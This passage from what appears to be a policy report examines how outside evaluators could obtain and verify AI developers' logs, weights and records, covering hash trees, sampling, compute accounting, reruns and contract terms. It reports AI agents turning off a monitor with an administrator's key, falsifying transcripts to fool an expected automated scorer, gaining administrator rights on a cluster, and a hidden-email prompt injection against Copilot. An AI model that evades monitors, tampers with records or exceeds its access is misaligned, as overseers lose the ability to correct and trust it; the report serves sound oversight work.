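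Split custody is the best option for logs, raw reasoning and incident files, but it is also the easiest to get wrong because it has more parts than the others. The IACR's mistake shows that even experts can choose the wrong threshold. A regulator or an independent supervisor would still have to decide when an investigation justified opening the evidence, since key-holders such as a university or an escrow company have no particular skill at making that decision.

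Split custody also shouldn't put the evidence beyond the reach of all courts. If it did, people harmed by a developer could not obtain the evidence, and nobody could correct key-holders who abused their position.

### What should stay on site

Model weights are poorly suited to outside storage. Once stolen, they can be copied without limit and cannot be recovered, whereas a stolen log may embarrass a company or expose a security flaw that it can fix. Hurel and colleagues put model theft first among the risks they list. Each extra copy gives attackers another target, and encryption does not remove the danger because someone has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

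The developer could instead keep an archived copy of the weights in sealed storage on its own premises, where a later evaluator would run her tests. An outside body would hold a fingerprint of the file so that she could confirm she was testing the same model. Charnock and colleagues point out that working on site allows stronger physical security than remote access, and lets developers supervise evaluators and limit what they take with them.

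The archive should include the software, settings and tools that the model used, because the weights alone may not be enough to reconstruct an incident. Even a complete archive may not reproduce the original behaviour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that an AI system can respond differently to the same input, so an evaluator might have to rerun the events of Agent 17's night many times to estimate how likely the agent was to turn off its monitor.

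Large training datasets, customers' personal data and detailed maps of a company's security could also stay on site, because an evaluator often needs the answer to a specific question about them rather than a copy.

The developer can destroy what it stores, which is the same risk that made the key-holders inadequate. Seals would show that somebody had opened the archive, but they could not restore its contents. For weights, this risk may be acceptable if the developer keeps two sealed copies at separate sites and outsiders check both regularly. Outsiders would then notice if the copies were destroyed, and logs held elsewhere would still show what the model had done. The risk is harder to accept for logs. Stolen logs would do less damage than stolen weights, so there is less reason to leave them with the developer, and the missing logs might be the only record of what happened.

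Sealed storage also needs a plan for bankruptcy or a sale. The agreement could require the developer to transfer the archived weights to a secure government facility or another developer's sealed store before it lost control of the building. The recipient would be allowed to preserve the model and let evaluators test it there, but not to use it for anything else.

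## How can outsiders tell that the evidence is authentic and complete?

A custodian can keep a log safe without knowing whether it is true, because the developer creates the log before anyone else receives a copy. Before the copy goes out, someone at the company or an AI agent could change a line, record something that never happened, or leave out a whole cluster. Outsiders need different checks for each of these problems, and some checks are much closer to practical use than others.

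### How a fingerprint exposes an edit

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the fingerprint to the file, or to make a second file that matches it. A developer can therefore make a *cryptographic commitment* to a log by giving an outsider its fingerprint, which doesn't reveal the log but stops the developer from swapping in a different one undetected.

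*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) points out that software has to put every record into one fixed format before fingerprinting it. If one system writes a time as "02:14" and another as "2:14 am", the same event gets two fingerprints, and a genuine record looks altered. A fingerprint can also reveal a record's contents. If a record can only read "Approved" or "Denied", an outsider can fingerprint both words and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each record before fingerprinting it prevents this.

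A busy developer would produce millions of fingerprints. A *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, combines them into one. For the four lines of Agent 17's log, with H as the hash function, the software would calculate

h1 = H(02:11 line), h2 = H(02:13 line), h3 = H(02:14 line), h4 = H(06:40 line)

left = H(h1, h2)

right = H(h3, h4)

root = H(left, right)

If anyone changes the 02:14 line, h3 changes, and so do the right-hand branch and the root. An evaluator can check that line without seeing the other three, using only the line, h4 and the left-hand branch. She calculates h3, the right-hand branch and then the root, and compares her root with the original. Doubling the length of the log adds only one fingerprint to this check, so a log of ten million sessions would require 24 fingerprints.

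#### Lodging the root outside the company

If the developer had the only copy of the root, it could delete the 02:14 line, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original. The developer therefore has to send each root to someone it doesn't control as soon as the software calculates it. Brömme proposes a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep, but accepts that a time-stamping service or a public log could work as well. An evaluator or regulator could also store the roots. The recipients should compare what they receive, because a developer could otherwise send different roots to different people.

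A lodged root shows that the record existed by the time of lodging, so any delay leaves time for tampering. If the company lodged one root at 07:00 each day, someone would have almost five hours to remove the 02:14 line. Lodging a root every hour would reduce this to 46 minutes. Numbering each record and including the previous root in each new tree would also reveal whether a night's records were missing.

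*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces the method to the time-stamping work of the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, and to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Its use for AI agents is much newer. The paper's experimental system, also called NovaFabric, seals the record of an agent's run with a signature, a timestamp and a hash tree. It detected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested, but no independent verifier has tried it yet.

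Its speed looks adequate. In a test with 314 machines, it accepted up to 61.6 requests a second without losing any, although the slowest 1 per cent took around 27 seconds or longer. If each agent session needed one request, that rate would cover about 160 million sessions a month, 16 times the number run by the hypothetical company in an earlier example.

### A perfect fingerprint of a false record

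A hash tree protects false records as well as true ones. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that anyone who holds NovaFabric's signing key can sign a false record and that no later check would detect it. The records can also be incomplete. In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric recorded every expected call to a model but, on average, only about 65 per cent of the types of evidence it was supposed to capture.

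According to METR, many of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, so they looked for ways to falsify or delete parts of those transcripts. METR believes OpenAI had never set up such a check. The falsified passages METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

METR found no case in which an agent successfully altered a transcript or message after it was written, but it couldn't rule this out. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on a cluster running the software that hosted their message board. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. If an outside body had received hourly roots of the board, the investigators could have checked the copy against them. Instead, they judged tampering unlikely because they saw no successful attempt and thought the agents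 had little reason to make one.

Outside roots would have exposed changes to old messages, but not a command that the transcript recorded wrongly from the start. The recorder also has to be beyond the agent's reach to prevent that. A recorder inside the agent's own sandbox can capture only what the sandbox reports, and the agent may control the sandbox. It is much harder for the agent to falsify the record when its commands have to pass through a recorder on a separate machine.

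Cankaya proposes a more ambitious version in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Simple devices on a data centre's network cables would fingerprint all the traffic that passes. The outside verifier would receive the fingerprints, while the developer kept the data. Because the devices would capture all the traffic, the developer could not choose which events to record. But they would miss anything an agent did inside a server without sending data over a monitored cable.

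Cankaya designed the system for treaties between rival states, and it is still a proposal. Similar equipment already captures traffic for other purposes, and Deutsche Börse uses 60 such devices on its exchange network in Frankfurt. Cankaya's target is for the system to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

An easier way to find false or missing entries is to compare two records made by different systems. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) applies this method to AI providers that charge customers by the token. Its audit pairs each request that the provider visibly accepted with exactly one receipt, which exposes missing or duplicate receipts. An evaluator could likewise match a key server's logins with the agents' logs. A login without a matching log line would reveal an omission, even if every fingerprint was correct.

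### When a true record does not settle the question

Investigators often need to answer legal questions about an event as well as establish what happened. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that they can answer such a question from a record only if it labels events in a way that matches the legal category, such as "personal data", and includes the relationship that the answer depends on, such as who had authorised whom. Agent 17's log includes neither the labels nor the relationships.

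| Legal question | What Agent 17's log shows | What else the record would need |
|---|---|---|
| Was the agent's authority valid? | The administrator's key worked at 02:13 | Who had granted the authority, for which tasks, and whether anyone had revoked it |
| Could a person have intervened? | An engineer turned the monitor back on at 06:40 | Who was on duty with the power to stop the agent, and how long they had |
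| Did protected data leave the company? | Nothing | What kind of data the agent handled and where it sent them |
| Did confidential information reach someone who should not have had it? | Nothing | Which source each message drew on, and who was allowed to see that source |

The last question is the hardest to answer from a list of actions. In Janssen's example, one agent reads confidential files about a company takeover and another sends messages to a trading desk. Both actions are permitted. The firm has a problem only if information from the files reaches the traders, and an ordinary log does not record where a message's content came from.

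Janssen presents the two features as necessary but not sufficient, since someone could still mislabel or omit events. The argument rests mostly on logic. No results have yet been reported from a planned experiment in which panels of experts would try to answer questions using different kinds of records. Still, Janssen's advice that the parties decide which questions a log must answer before they choose its format seems sound, because years later it may be impossible to find out, for example, who was on duty at 02:14.

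### How many records to check

An evaluator can't read ten million sessions, but she can sample them, using the same calculation as for the chip inventory. If p is the share of records that are bad and n is the number she draws at random,

chance of finding at least one bad record = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the records are bad, an outsider who checks 299 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad record. If only 0.1 per cent are bad, she needs to check 2,995 for the same chance. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so random sampling suits very large companies.

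The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **The list is complete and fixed before the draw.** The developer has to commit to all the records first, or it could tidy up only the ones she picks. In Cankaya's design, a developer fails the check outright if it can't produce a chosen record or if the record doesn't match its fingerprint.
- **The draw is random.** If the developer can predict or influence which records she will pick, it can keep the bad ones out of her sample.
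- **She recognises a bad record when she sees one.** If she misses half of them, the effective share falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and she needs 598 draws instead of 299.

The last assumption may not hold when AI systems read the evidence. METR's analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

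Rare events are a bigger problem. Suppose 700 of ten million sessions were bad, roughly the number of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluator would have to draw almost 43,000 sessions at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad one, far more than the 1,300 or so transcripts in METR's investigation. So she should also read every session of certain kinds, such as those where an agent used an administrator's key or changed a monitoring setting.

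Even a modest chance of detection may deter a developer that wants to keep its cheating secret. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography, under which cheating does not pay if

chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

But a wrong fingerprint could come from cheating, a software bug or a faulty memory chip, and the failed check alone doesn't show which. If a developer can always blame a malfunction, it faces milder consequences when caught, so the checks deter cheating less. The agreement is unlikely to last, however, if outsiders treat every bug as fraud. Cankaya therefore wants tests that identify common false alarms in advance, and an agreed procedure for investigating the rest.

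### Finding the records that nobody made

If a developer never logged one of its clusters, none of that cluster's sessions would be on the list. An evaluator could read every record she was offered and find nothing wrong. The formula uses the share of bad records among those that exist, so drawing more records would not reveal the missing sessions.

*Compute accounting* can reveal such a gap by subtracting the work that the logs explain from the work that the chips could have done. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company has 100,000 chips running for a 30-day month, or 720 hours, and that its logs explain 94 per cent of that time:

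total = 100,000 × 720 = 72 million chip-hours

explained = 0.94 × 72 million = 67.68 million chip-hours

unexplained = 72 million − 67.68 million = 4.32 million chip-hours

That is equivalent to 6,000 chips running all month. If each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than half the training threshold in the EU's AI Act. The evaluator now knows how many hours the company has to explain, which she could not have learned from the logs alone. The missing hours don't prove that the company trained a secret model, because chips sit idle, jobs crash, and engineers run tests without logging them.

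The result is only as reliable as the measurements. If they could be wrong by 3 per cent, the company could hide more than 2 million chip-hours within the margin of error.

Counting hours is also crude, because a chip can run well below its capacity. Baker and colleagues report that chips use anywhere from less than 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their capacity, depending on the task, hardware and software. A developer could log an inefficient job and secretly run a second one on the spare capacity. Power meters help, but there is no simple way to calculate a chip's rate of computation from its electricity use.

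A developer could also exaggerate the work it declares so that the total appears to add up. It might claim to have run the same job five times when it ran it once, or submit a program full of calculations that it never performed. Evaluators could look for duplicate jobs, but Baker and colleagues consider the padded program harder to catch. Compute accounting based on a company's own job schedules and chip inventory can reveal large gaps, but it can't yet rule out cheating by a determined developer.

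### Running the work again

An evaluator can sometimes test whether a record is true by repeating the work it describes. Suppose a log records that a certain model gave a certain answer to a prompt. The developer commits to the model, the prompt, the answer and the *seed*, a number that fixes the model's random choices. The evaluator then runs the model with the same prompt and seed on a computer she trusts and compares the answers.

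Reruns often differ slightly even when no one has cheated, because computers round their results and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. A machine that kept only four digits and added 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would round away each 0.4 and get 1,000. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 1,001. AI chips make billions of such additions, and a tiny difference can occasionally change a word in the model's output.

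*DiFR* (2025) allows for this noise. It fixes the random seed, which leaves few valid choices for each token, and measures how far the provider's answer departs from the evaluator's rerun. In tests, 300 tokens were enough to tell almost perfectly whether a provider had substituted a heavily compressed version of the model. The provider has no extra costs, but the evaluator has to pay for the rerun. The code is public and works with vLLM, a popular program for running language models.

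Cankaya would reproduce the rounding exactly instead. The developer would record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, with software not yet optimised for speed. The full design also hides the developer's claimed answer from the machine doing the rerun, so that a compromised machine can't copy it.

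With *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and asks for a mathematical proof only after the answers arrive. Because the provider can't tell which requests will be audited, it can't serve only those honestly. This method suits models that the public can use. For internal agents, the auditor would need a way to send requests from inside the company.

Evaluators could check training in a similar way, by rerunning it between two neighbouring checkpoints chosen at random. A dishonest developer might join pieces of different training runs and present them as one. Only the joins would be false, and a random sample would probably miss them, so evaluators would also need a test that takes little enough compute to run on every part of the training. Researchers have tested the defences only in limited experiments. One of the strongest, a verifiably random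 order of training data, doesn't work when a model generates its own data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning.

A successful rerun can confirm that the model wrote a command when it received a particular input, but not that the input was true or that the company's machine carried out the command. In the falsified passages from the Hugging Face attack, the recorded commands differed from the ones that ran, so rerunning the model would probably not have exposed the falsification.

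### Checking data without seeing them

An outsider needs the model to rerun a test, but the developer may not want to hand it over. *Confidential computing*, a feature of some recent AI chips, lets two parties combine private data without showing it to each other. Both first inspect the program that will run the test. Each then encrypts its data so that only this program, running on a particular chip, can decrypt it. The chip runs the program, signs the result and releases nothing else.

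*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. They showed that the parties could inspect the code together and then run it on private data from several organisations. Keeping the data private also benefits the evaluator, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass.

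Harack thinks companies and government institutes could use this approach at scale today, and that it is probably secure enough for commercial models. He would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Baker and colleagues also expect attackers could hack current versions. For a national guaranteed minimum, where the developer is the main suspect, the technology may be good enough to start with if someone checks that the developer hasn't tampered with the chips.

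A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it. It doesn't require a trusted chip, but producing the proof takes a lot of computation. Cankaya reports that an early system, ZKML, needed about an hour, 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory to prove one calculation by a model with 81 million parameters, or weights. A newer system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one graphics chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens.

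Each proof takes 803 seconds, which is slow, but random sampling makes the method more practical. Producing 2,995 proofs would occupy 28 chips in a fleet of 100,000 for about a day. Frontier models are much larger than the one tested. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times the size would need about ten times as much computing per proof, but this extrapolates a trend from small models. The proofs also use whole numbers, so they don't exactly reproduce the rounding on real AI chips.

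Zero-knowledge proofs are best at showing that someone performed a calculation correctly, but judging whether an agent tried to evade its monitor requires interpretation. For such questions, Cankaya points to Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The developer reveals very little, but the files could contain text written to mislead the auditor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified parts of their transcripts because they expected an automated reader, and other agents might do the same if they expected an AI auditor.

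## What would developers and outside evaluators have to agree on?

Most checks on whether evidence is authentic and complete need the developer's help. Unless a law compels it, a company will give that help only if it has agreed to. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues describe what such an agreement could contain. They want both sides to settle the terms before the work starts, which is sensible because neither side knows yet what the evaluator will find.

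### What the evaluator may see

The parties could define the scope of an assessment as a list of systems or a list of questions. Charnock and colleagues start with questions about agent monitoring, agent permissions and model alignment, and would later add the protection of model weights and any promises to slow development. A developer may fairly hesitate over agent permissions, because the evaluator would learn how the company's sandboxes and network rules work, and those details would also help an attacker. Nobody seems to have tried such a review yet, so a short pilot would be a reasonable start.

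Whatever the scope, the contract should name each kind of evidence, because the same access level can cover different evidence in different schemes. Hurel and colleagues put a model's raw reasoning at AL2, but the scheme they borrow puts it at AL1.

Within the agreed scope, the developer could approve access to each item separately or give the evaluator *parity*, meaning the same access as its own staff. Charnock and colleagues recommend parity with employees who assess similar risks, or with senior alignment researchers. An evaluator whose contract bars them from joining a competitor for a time could be less likely to take secrets there than an employee who is free to join one. This partly answers the objection that a company has more control over its employees than over an outsider.

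Parity with employees doesn't help evaluators when the employees lack access themselves. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers couldn't use the locked model either, so parity would not have given METR access to it. A developer could also restrict what its staff can see shortly before an assessment. The contract therefore needs to guarantee the evaluator access to some fixed items, such as the independent log of agent sessions, regardless of employees' permissions.

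No list will cover everything an evaluator will need. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer agree to grant any relevant request unless it has a specific reason not to, rather than negotiate each extra request from scratch. Developers may object that requests take up staff time, that approving one too quickly could expose a system before anyone has secured it, or that the evaluator may not need what she is asking for. Giving developers a few working days to consider each request would address much of this objection.

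If the developer refuses a request for access, it could keep its reasons to itself, give them to the evaluator or publish them. Charnock and colleagues recommend telling the evaluator. Rosenbacke and colleagues also recommend publishing every limit on access, so that exceptions can't multiply unnoticed. But publishing a reason can reveal the secret that the refusal was meant to protect. If a company says that a log would reveal an unannounced product, everyone learns that the product exists. The developer could instead give the evaluator the full reason and publish a general one, such as "customer data", along with the evaluator's view of how much the refusal weakens her conclusions.

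### How long, and with how much warning

A fixed period is easiest to plan for, but the evaluator may run out of time, or ignore an unexpected finding because investigating it would delay the rest of her work. In negotiations, she can cite AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which states that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

A flexible assessment ends when the evaluator has completed the agreed tests or gathered enough evidence to answer each question. It needs a maximum length because the evaluator and developer may disagree about how much evidence is enough.

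Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, with flexible reviews as a stopgap. They argue that developers change their internal models and monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. The US nuclear regulator already keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without a federal inspector present.

Developers can fairly object to the cost of hosting evaluators all year, and there may not be enough qualified people to do the work. Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for years may also become reluctant to criticise them. Charnock et al. suggest that the embedded team's colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review its findings.

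The developer could also agree to unannounced checks, as food businesses in Britain must. It would know the period in which a check could come but not the day, so it would have less chance to tidy up. But visitors need vetting and company laptops, and a surprise visit might interrupt an expensive training run. Charnock and colleagues set out the case for such checks but leave them out of their recommended starting point. Their continuous model would make the checks easy, because an evaluator who already has a desk and a login could pick a random log to inspect without telling anyone first.

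### What may leave the building

Developers and evaluators could rely on a confidentiality agreement alone, or add physical controls. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank gives the inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to its systems. In patent cases in northern California, the other side's experts read secret source code on a secured computer at a lawyer's office. They cannot take copies away, and the owner logs every inspection.

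Charnock and colleagues recommend similar controls, including company-managed devices and restrictions on offsite copies. In return, developers could let evaluators see more inside the building. A company could reasonably worry that evaluators will overhear things unrelated to their work, so it may want to seat them away from other teams.

Too much company control would hurt the assessment, though. A company that could read the evaluator's notes would learn which employees had criticised it, so she could leave her notes with an escrow agent. A ban on offsite copies should also exempt the encrypted logs that outside custodians hold, because those logs protect against deletion.

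In August, OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from METR's report. Charnock and colleagues want developers to have a narrower right, which they compare with Dario Amodei's proposal. Under that proposal, a developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

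Developers have a good case for making the final decision on security details, because they would suffer most from a mistake. The term "commercially sensitive" is harder to accept without a definition, because it could cover news of a serious safety failure that might drive customers away. The contract could limit the term to information that would help a competitor build or sell a product, and let an independent arbitrator settle disputes within a week.

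### What happens to the findings

The evaluator could publish nothing, only a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the evidence behind it. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would publish a reply stating which recommendations it will adopt and by when, and why it rejects the others.

If a published statement says only that an evaluation took place, readers could assume the company passed. But detailed reports take longer to check and could expose a weakness before anyone fixes it. Evaluators can also be wrong. It is reasonable to give the developer a short period to correct errors and make urgent repairs, and to publish its reply alongside the report.

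A reluctant developer might also ask for an *exit clause*, letting it withdraw before the findings are published. Charnock and colleagues discuss a version that would still tell the public the purpose and dates of the assessment. This would have been better than the silent exit in METR's Frontier Risk Report, but a company could still use it to hide its worst results, so the clause belongs in a pilot, not in a guaranteed minimum.

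Some findings need action before the next quarterly report. METR's exercise at Anthropic had no publicly described procedure for handling them, but when METR found a bug that had left subagents' work unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. Goodwill may be enough when a repair is quick, but it is less dependable when the repair would delay a valuable product.

Charnock and colleagues would have the evaluator report first to a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and, as the practice matures, to a government agency. Rosenbacke and colleagues add a time limit for each step and an outsider who can halt certain actions, such as a very large training run. Developers may worry that an evaluator will go to the government over an ordinary disagreement.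 The contract could limit reports to the government to imminent dangers and likely breaches of the law, while preserving any whistleblowing rights the evaluator has.

Charnock and colleagues give termination the least attention, mentioning it mainly through exit clauses and procedures for revoking access. It may be the most important term for a guaranteed minimum, because a developer that can leave at will can threaten to leave over any other term. The developer needs to be able to block an evaluator's account immediately if somebody steals her password, but it can do this without ending the assessment. The contract could require it to restore her access, or admit a replacement, within a few days. If the developer did end the contract, the evaluator could still publish what she had found, and the custodians would keep the records they had already received.

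### What developers fear

Developers' main concerns are theft of their models, loss of trade secrets, legal liability and delay. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out a cautious position on behalf of the industry, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" as a complement to a company's own safety work. An assessor might confirm the company's tests, try different ones or supply missing expertise. Assessors would first have to show that they can protect sensitive information, and would then receive only what they need.

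The report appeared a year before the chief executives' pledges and describes what members do or are considering, so it may understate what they would accept now. Under the Frontier Model Forum's principle, evaluators have to justify requesting access, whereas GovAI's proposal would make developers justify refusing it.

The framework by Hurel and colleagues helps address concerns about theft and trade secrets because it matches each type of access to particular risks and controls. Responsibility for each control falls to the developer, the evaluator or both. The framework also challenges the assumption that limited access is safe and deep access is dangerous. Someone who can only ask a model questions may still be able to train an imitation on its answers, and a stolen password can give a thief access to much more than its owner was meant to see.

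The risks and examples below come from Hurel and colleagues. The contract terms are suggestions, mostly based on the safeguards that Charnock and colleagues list.

| Risk | Example | Term that would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | OpenAI said that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, may have trained models on answers from OpenAI's | Session limits and automatic alerts for unusual use |
| Reconstruction of the company's methods | US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing details of its AI data centres | No offsite copies; a waiting period before joining a competitor |
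| Manipulation of the model | The maker of WormGPT, a criminal chatbot, claimed to have trained an open model further on data about malware | Evaluators may alter only a separate copy |
| Bypassing of safeguards | Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data | Evaluators report methods privately and allow time for repairs |
| Accidental exposure | Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a file-sharing network after the company gave it to approved researchers | Weights stay on the developer's machines |
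| Stolen login details | Attackers used access tokens from a sales chatbot to take data from companies' Salesforce systems | Two-factor login; sensitive work only on site |
| Access that outlasts the work | An Anthropic contractor left a folder of instructions open to the public | Accounts expire automatically |

Most of these examples did not involve evaluators, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the risks are still hypothetical. The LLaMA case comes closest to involving them, since Meta had intended the model for outside researchers. It is a good reason to bring evaluators to the model instead of sending the model to them, but it gives little reason to oppose embedded assessments, in which the weights never leave the developer.

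Liability is harder to remove. The parties can agree on what to do if a court demands the evaluator's records. The developer can also give her a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue her for good-faith work within the agreed scope, but this doesn't protect the company. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will largely have to accept the risk that an assessment uncovers something damaging, because that is its purpose.

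Standard contracts and a staff member to coordinate the visit would reduce delays. Incidents also cause delays. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had temporarily slowed its model development and caused great cost and delay to its research. Nobody knows whether an earlier assessment would have prevented the attack, so this shows only that a few weeks of inspection could be less disruptive than an incident.

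NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, warns that pressure to accept outside scrutiny may make companies examine themselves less rigorously. For example, an engineer might leave a worrying guess out of a memo that outsiders will read. The agency still considers self-assessment unlikely to be enough, since companies tend to judge themselves more leniently. Letting the developer see findings privately before publication might limit the harm to internal scrutiny, but would not eliminate it.

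### Who pays, and who chooses

An evaluator may have excellent access and still soften her report if the developer can reward her for it. The AI Evaluator Forum has therefore proposed minimum conditions for embedded assessments. In Charnock and colleagues' summary, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment or other reward that depends on the result. Anthropic pays Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products, so it would struggle to meet the condition on commercial ties.

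Evaluators can refuse a fee to stay independent, as METR did at OpenAI, though METR still relied on the company's free computing credits. Unpaid evaluators also need funding from elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum leaves funding as a problem for future work and warns that assessments can't reach the necessary depth and scale until it is solved.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a pooled fund. Suppose five developers each pay $10 million a year to an independent body, which hires the evaluators. A developer that disliked a report could withhold its fifth of the money, but it couldn't cut off only the team that wrote the report. If developers paid two years in advance, the threat of withholding money would be weaker still. The $50 million a year would cover deep audits of all five companies, if Brundage and colleagues are right that each audit costs several million dollars a year.

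Pooling moves the problem to whoever runs the fund. If the five companies appointed its board, they could cut off funding to every demanding evaluator at once. Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow a stricter standard of independence from NASA, which has a separate team check the software that astronauts' lives depend on. The team has its own managers and budget, because a separate budget would be little use if the project's managers could still give the team orders. No such independent body exists yet for AI.

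A developer that picks its own evaluator can favour the one that asks the easiest questions, even if somebody else pays. The independent body could assign evaluators instead, with the developer allowed to object to individuals. States similarly approve or reject individual IAEA inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. A developer should have to justify each objection and be allowed only a few, or it could keep rejecting people until it got someone it liked.

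The UN-mandated scientific panel on AI has listed another option, *regulatory markets*. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, companies in such a market would buy oversight from private organisations that governments license and supervise. A developer could still choose among these organisations, but one that was too lenient might lose its licence.

Owning shares creates a less obvious conflict of interest. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer and may still own part of it. If an evaluator holds $500,000 of a company's shares and her honest report reduces their value by 2 per cent, she loses $10,000. If she held shares in a competitor, she would have an incentive to be too critical. Either holding is much like being paid according to the result, so she should sell it or evaluate a different company.

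An evaluator may also hope to work for the developer one day. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised, and a similar rule stops senior auditors from moving straight into a client's top financial jobs. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period for AI evaluators that would also cover the developer's competitors. The waiting period would discourage some good candidates, and few people can do this work, so Charnock and colleagues reject a ban on everyone with past connections to a developer and rely mainly on disclosure.

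### Why nobody wants to go first

Even a developer that finds all these terms reasonable might not sign, because the first company to give outside evaluators access takes on costs and legal risks that its competitors avoid.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose that opening up costs a developer 3 units. It also produces a benefit of 2 units for every developer, including itself, because fewer accidents mean less public distrust of the whole industry. With two developers, each would face these results:

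| | Competitor opens | Competitor stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer opens | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Developer stays closed | 2 | 0 |

Both would be better off if both opened (1 each) than if neither did (0 each), but each does better by staying closed, whatever the competitor does. Game theorists call this the *prisoner's dilemma*.

#### A contract that waits for enough signatures

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the most demanding parts of a supervision contract, such as an outsider's power to stop a release, should take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed. Many treaties work this way. A guarantee of access to evidence could carry the same condition.

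In the example, signing is safe for the developer because the contract takes effect only if both parties sign. If the competitor doesn't sign, the developer gets 0 either way. If the competitor signs, the developer gets 1 by signing and 0 by refusing.

The contract works less well with more companies. Suppose there are five developers and the contract takes effect once three sign. Each of the three signers then gets 3 × 2 − 3 = 3, while the two outsiders get 6 without giving evaluators any access. A fourth developer would get 4 × 2 − 3 = 5 by joining instead of 6, so it stays out. Requiring all five to sign would solve this but let any one developer block the contract, as a few governments have kept the nuclear test-ban treaty from entering into force for three decades.

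#### Benefits for those who take part

A developer will open up without waiting for others if

its share of the benefit + any reward for taking part > its cost

In the example, 2 plus the reward has to exceed 3, so a reward worth more than 1 unit is enough. That reward would also bring in the two outsiders. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to supply it by making supervision a condition of investment, insurance, computing and purchases. A hospital, for instance, might buy only from developers whose evaluators publish quarterly.

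The New York clearing house set a precedent before the United States had a central bank. When rumours spread about a member bank, the clearing house examined it and published the findings, and it could expel a bank that failed the examination. Membership was valuable enough that banks accepted these terms.

AI customers might not be so strict. If the best model came from a company that refused outside access, many would probably buy it anyway, and the developers that had granted access would have done so for no reward, as Rosenbacke and colleagues admit. A reward also encourages companies to do the least that earns it. Unless buyers can distinguish a three-week test from a year of embedded work, they will pay the same for both.

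#### A legal duty

A fine for staying closed changes the calculation as much as an equal reward for opening, but a developer can't avoid the fine by forgoing the reward. In the example, a fine of more than 1 unit would be enough for all five if it were certain to be imposed. A requirement, such as the annual outside audit in Illinois's SB 315, also covers companies that would never volunteer.

A legal duty to provide access has its own weaknesses. A developer could move some work to a country without one. The fixed costs weigh most on small companies, and the largest ones may try to write the rules. Laws also take time to pass, and legislators would be specifying kinds of access that hardly anyone has tested.

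The remedies work best in sequence. A contract among willing parties could start soonest and show which terms work, buyers could then give others a reason to join, and a law could require the rest to take part. Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest a small first step that one company could take alone by publishing who inside it can stop a release and who can overrule them. This should do the company little harm because it gives competitors no technical information, although it wouldn't give outsiders any access.

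### A refusal, from request to publication

Suppose a developer and an evaluator have signed an agreement with the terms discussed here. The developer says its monitors covered all agent activity in the spring. The evaluator asks for one week in March from the launch log, the independent record of every agent session. The developer doesn't want her to see it. The dates below are invented and count working days.

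| Day | What happens | How the developer could stall | Term that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She requests the log | Call it out of scope | The scope covers any record relevant to the agreed question |
| 6 | The reply is due | Keep "looking into it" | Silence after five days counts as a refusal |
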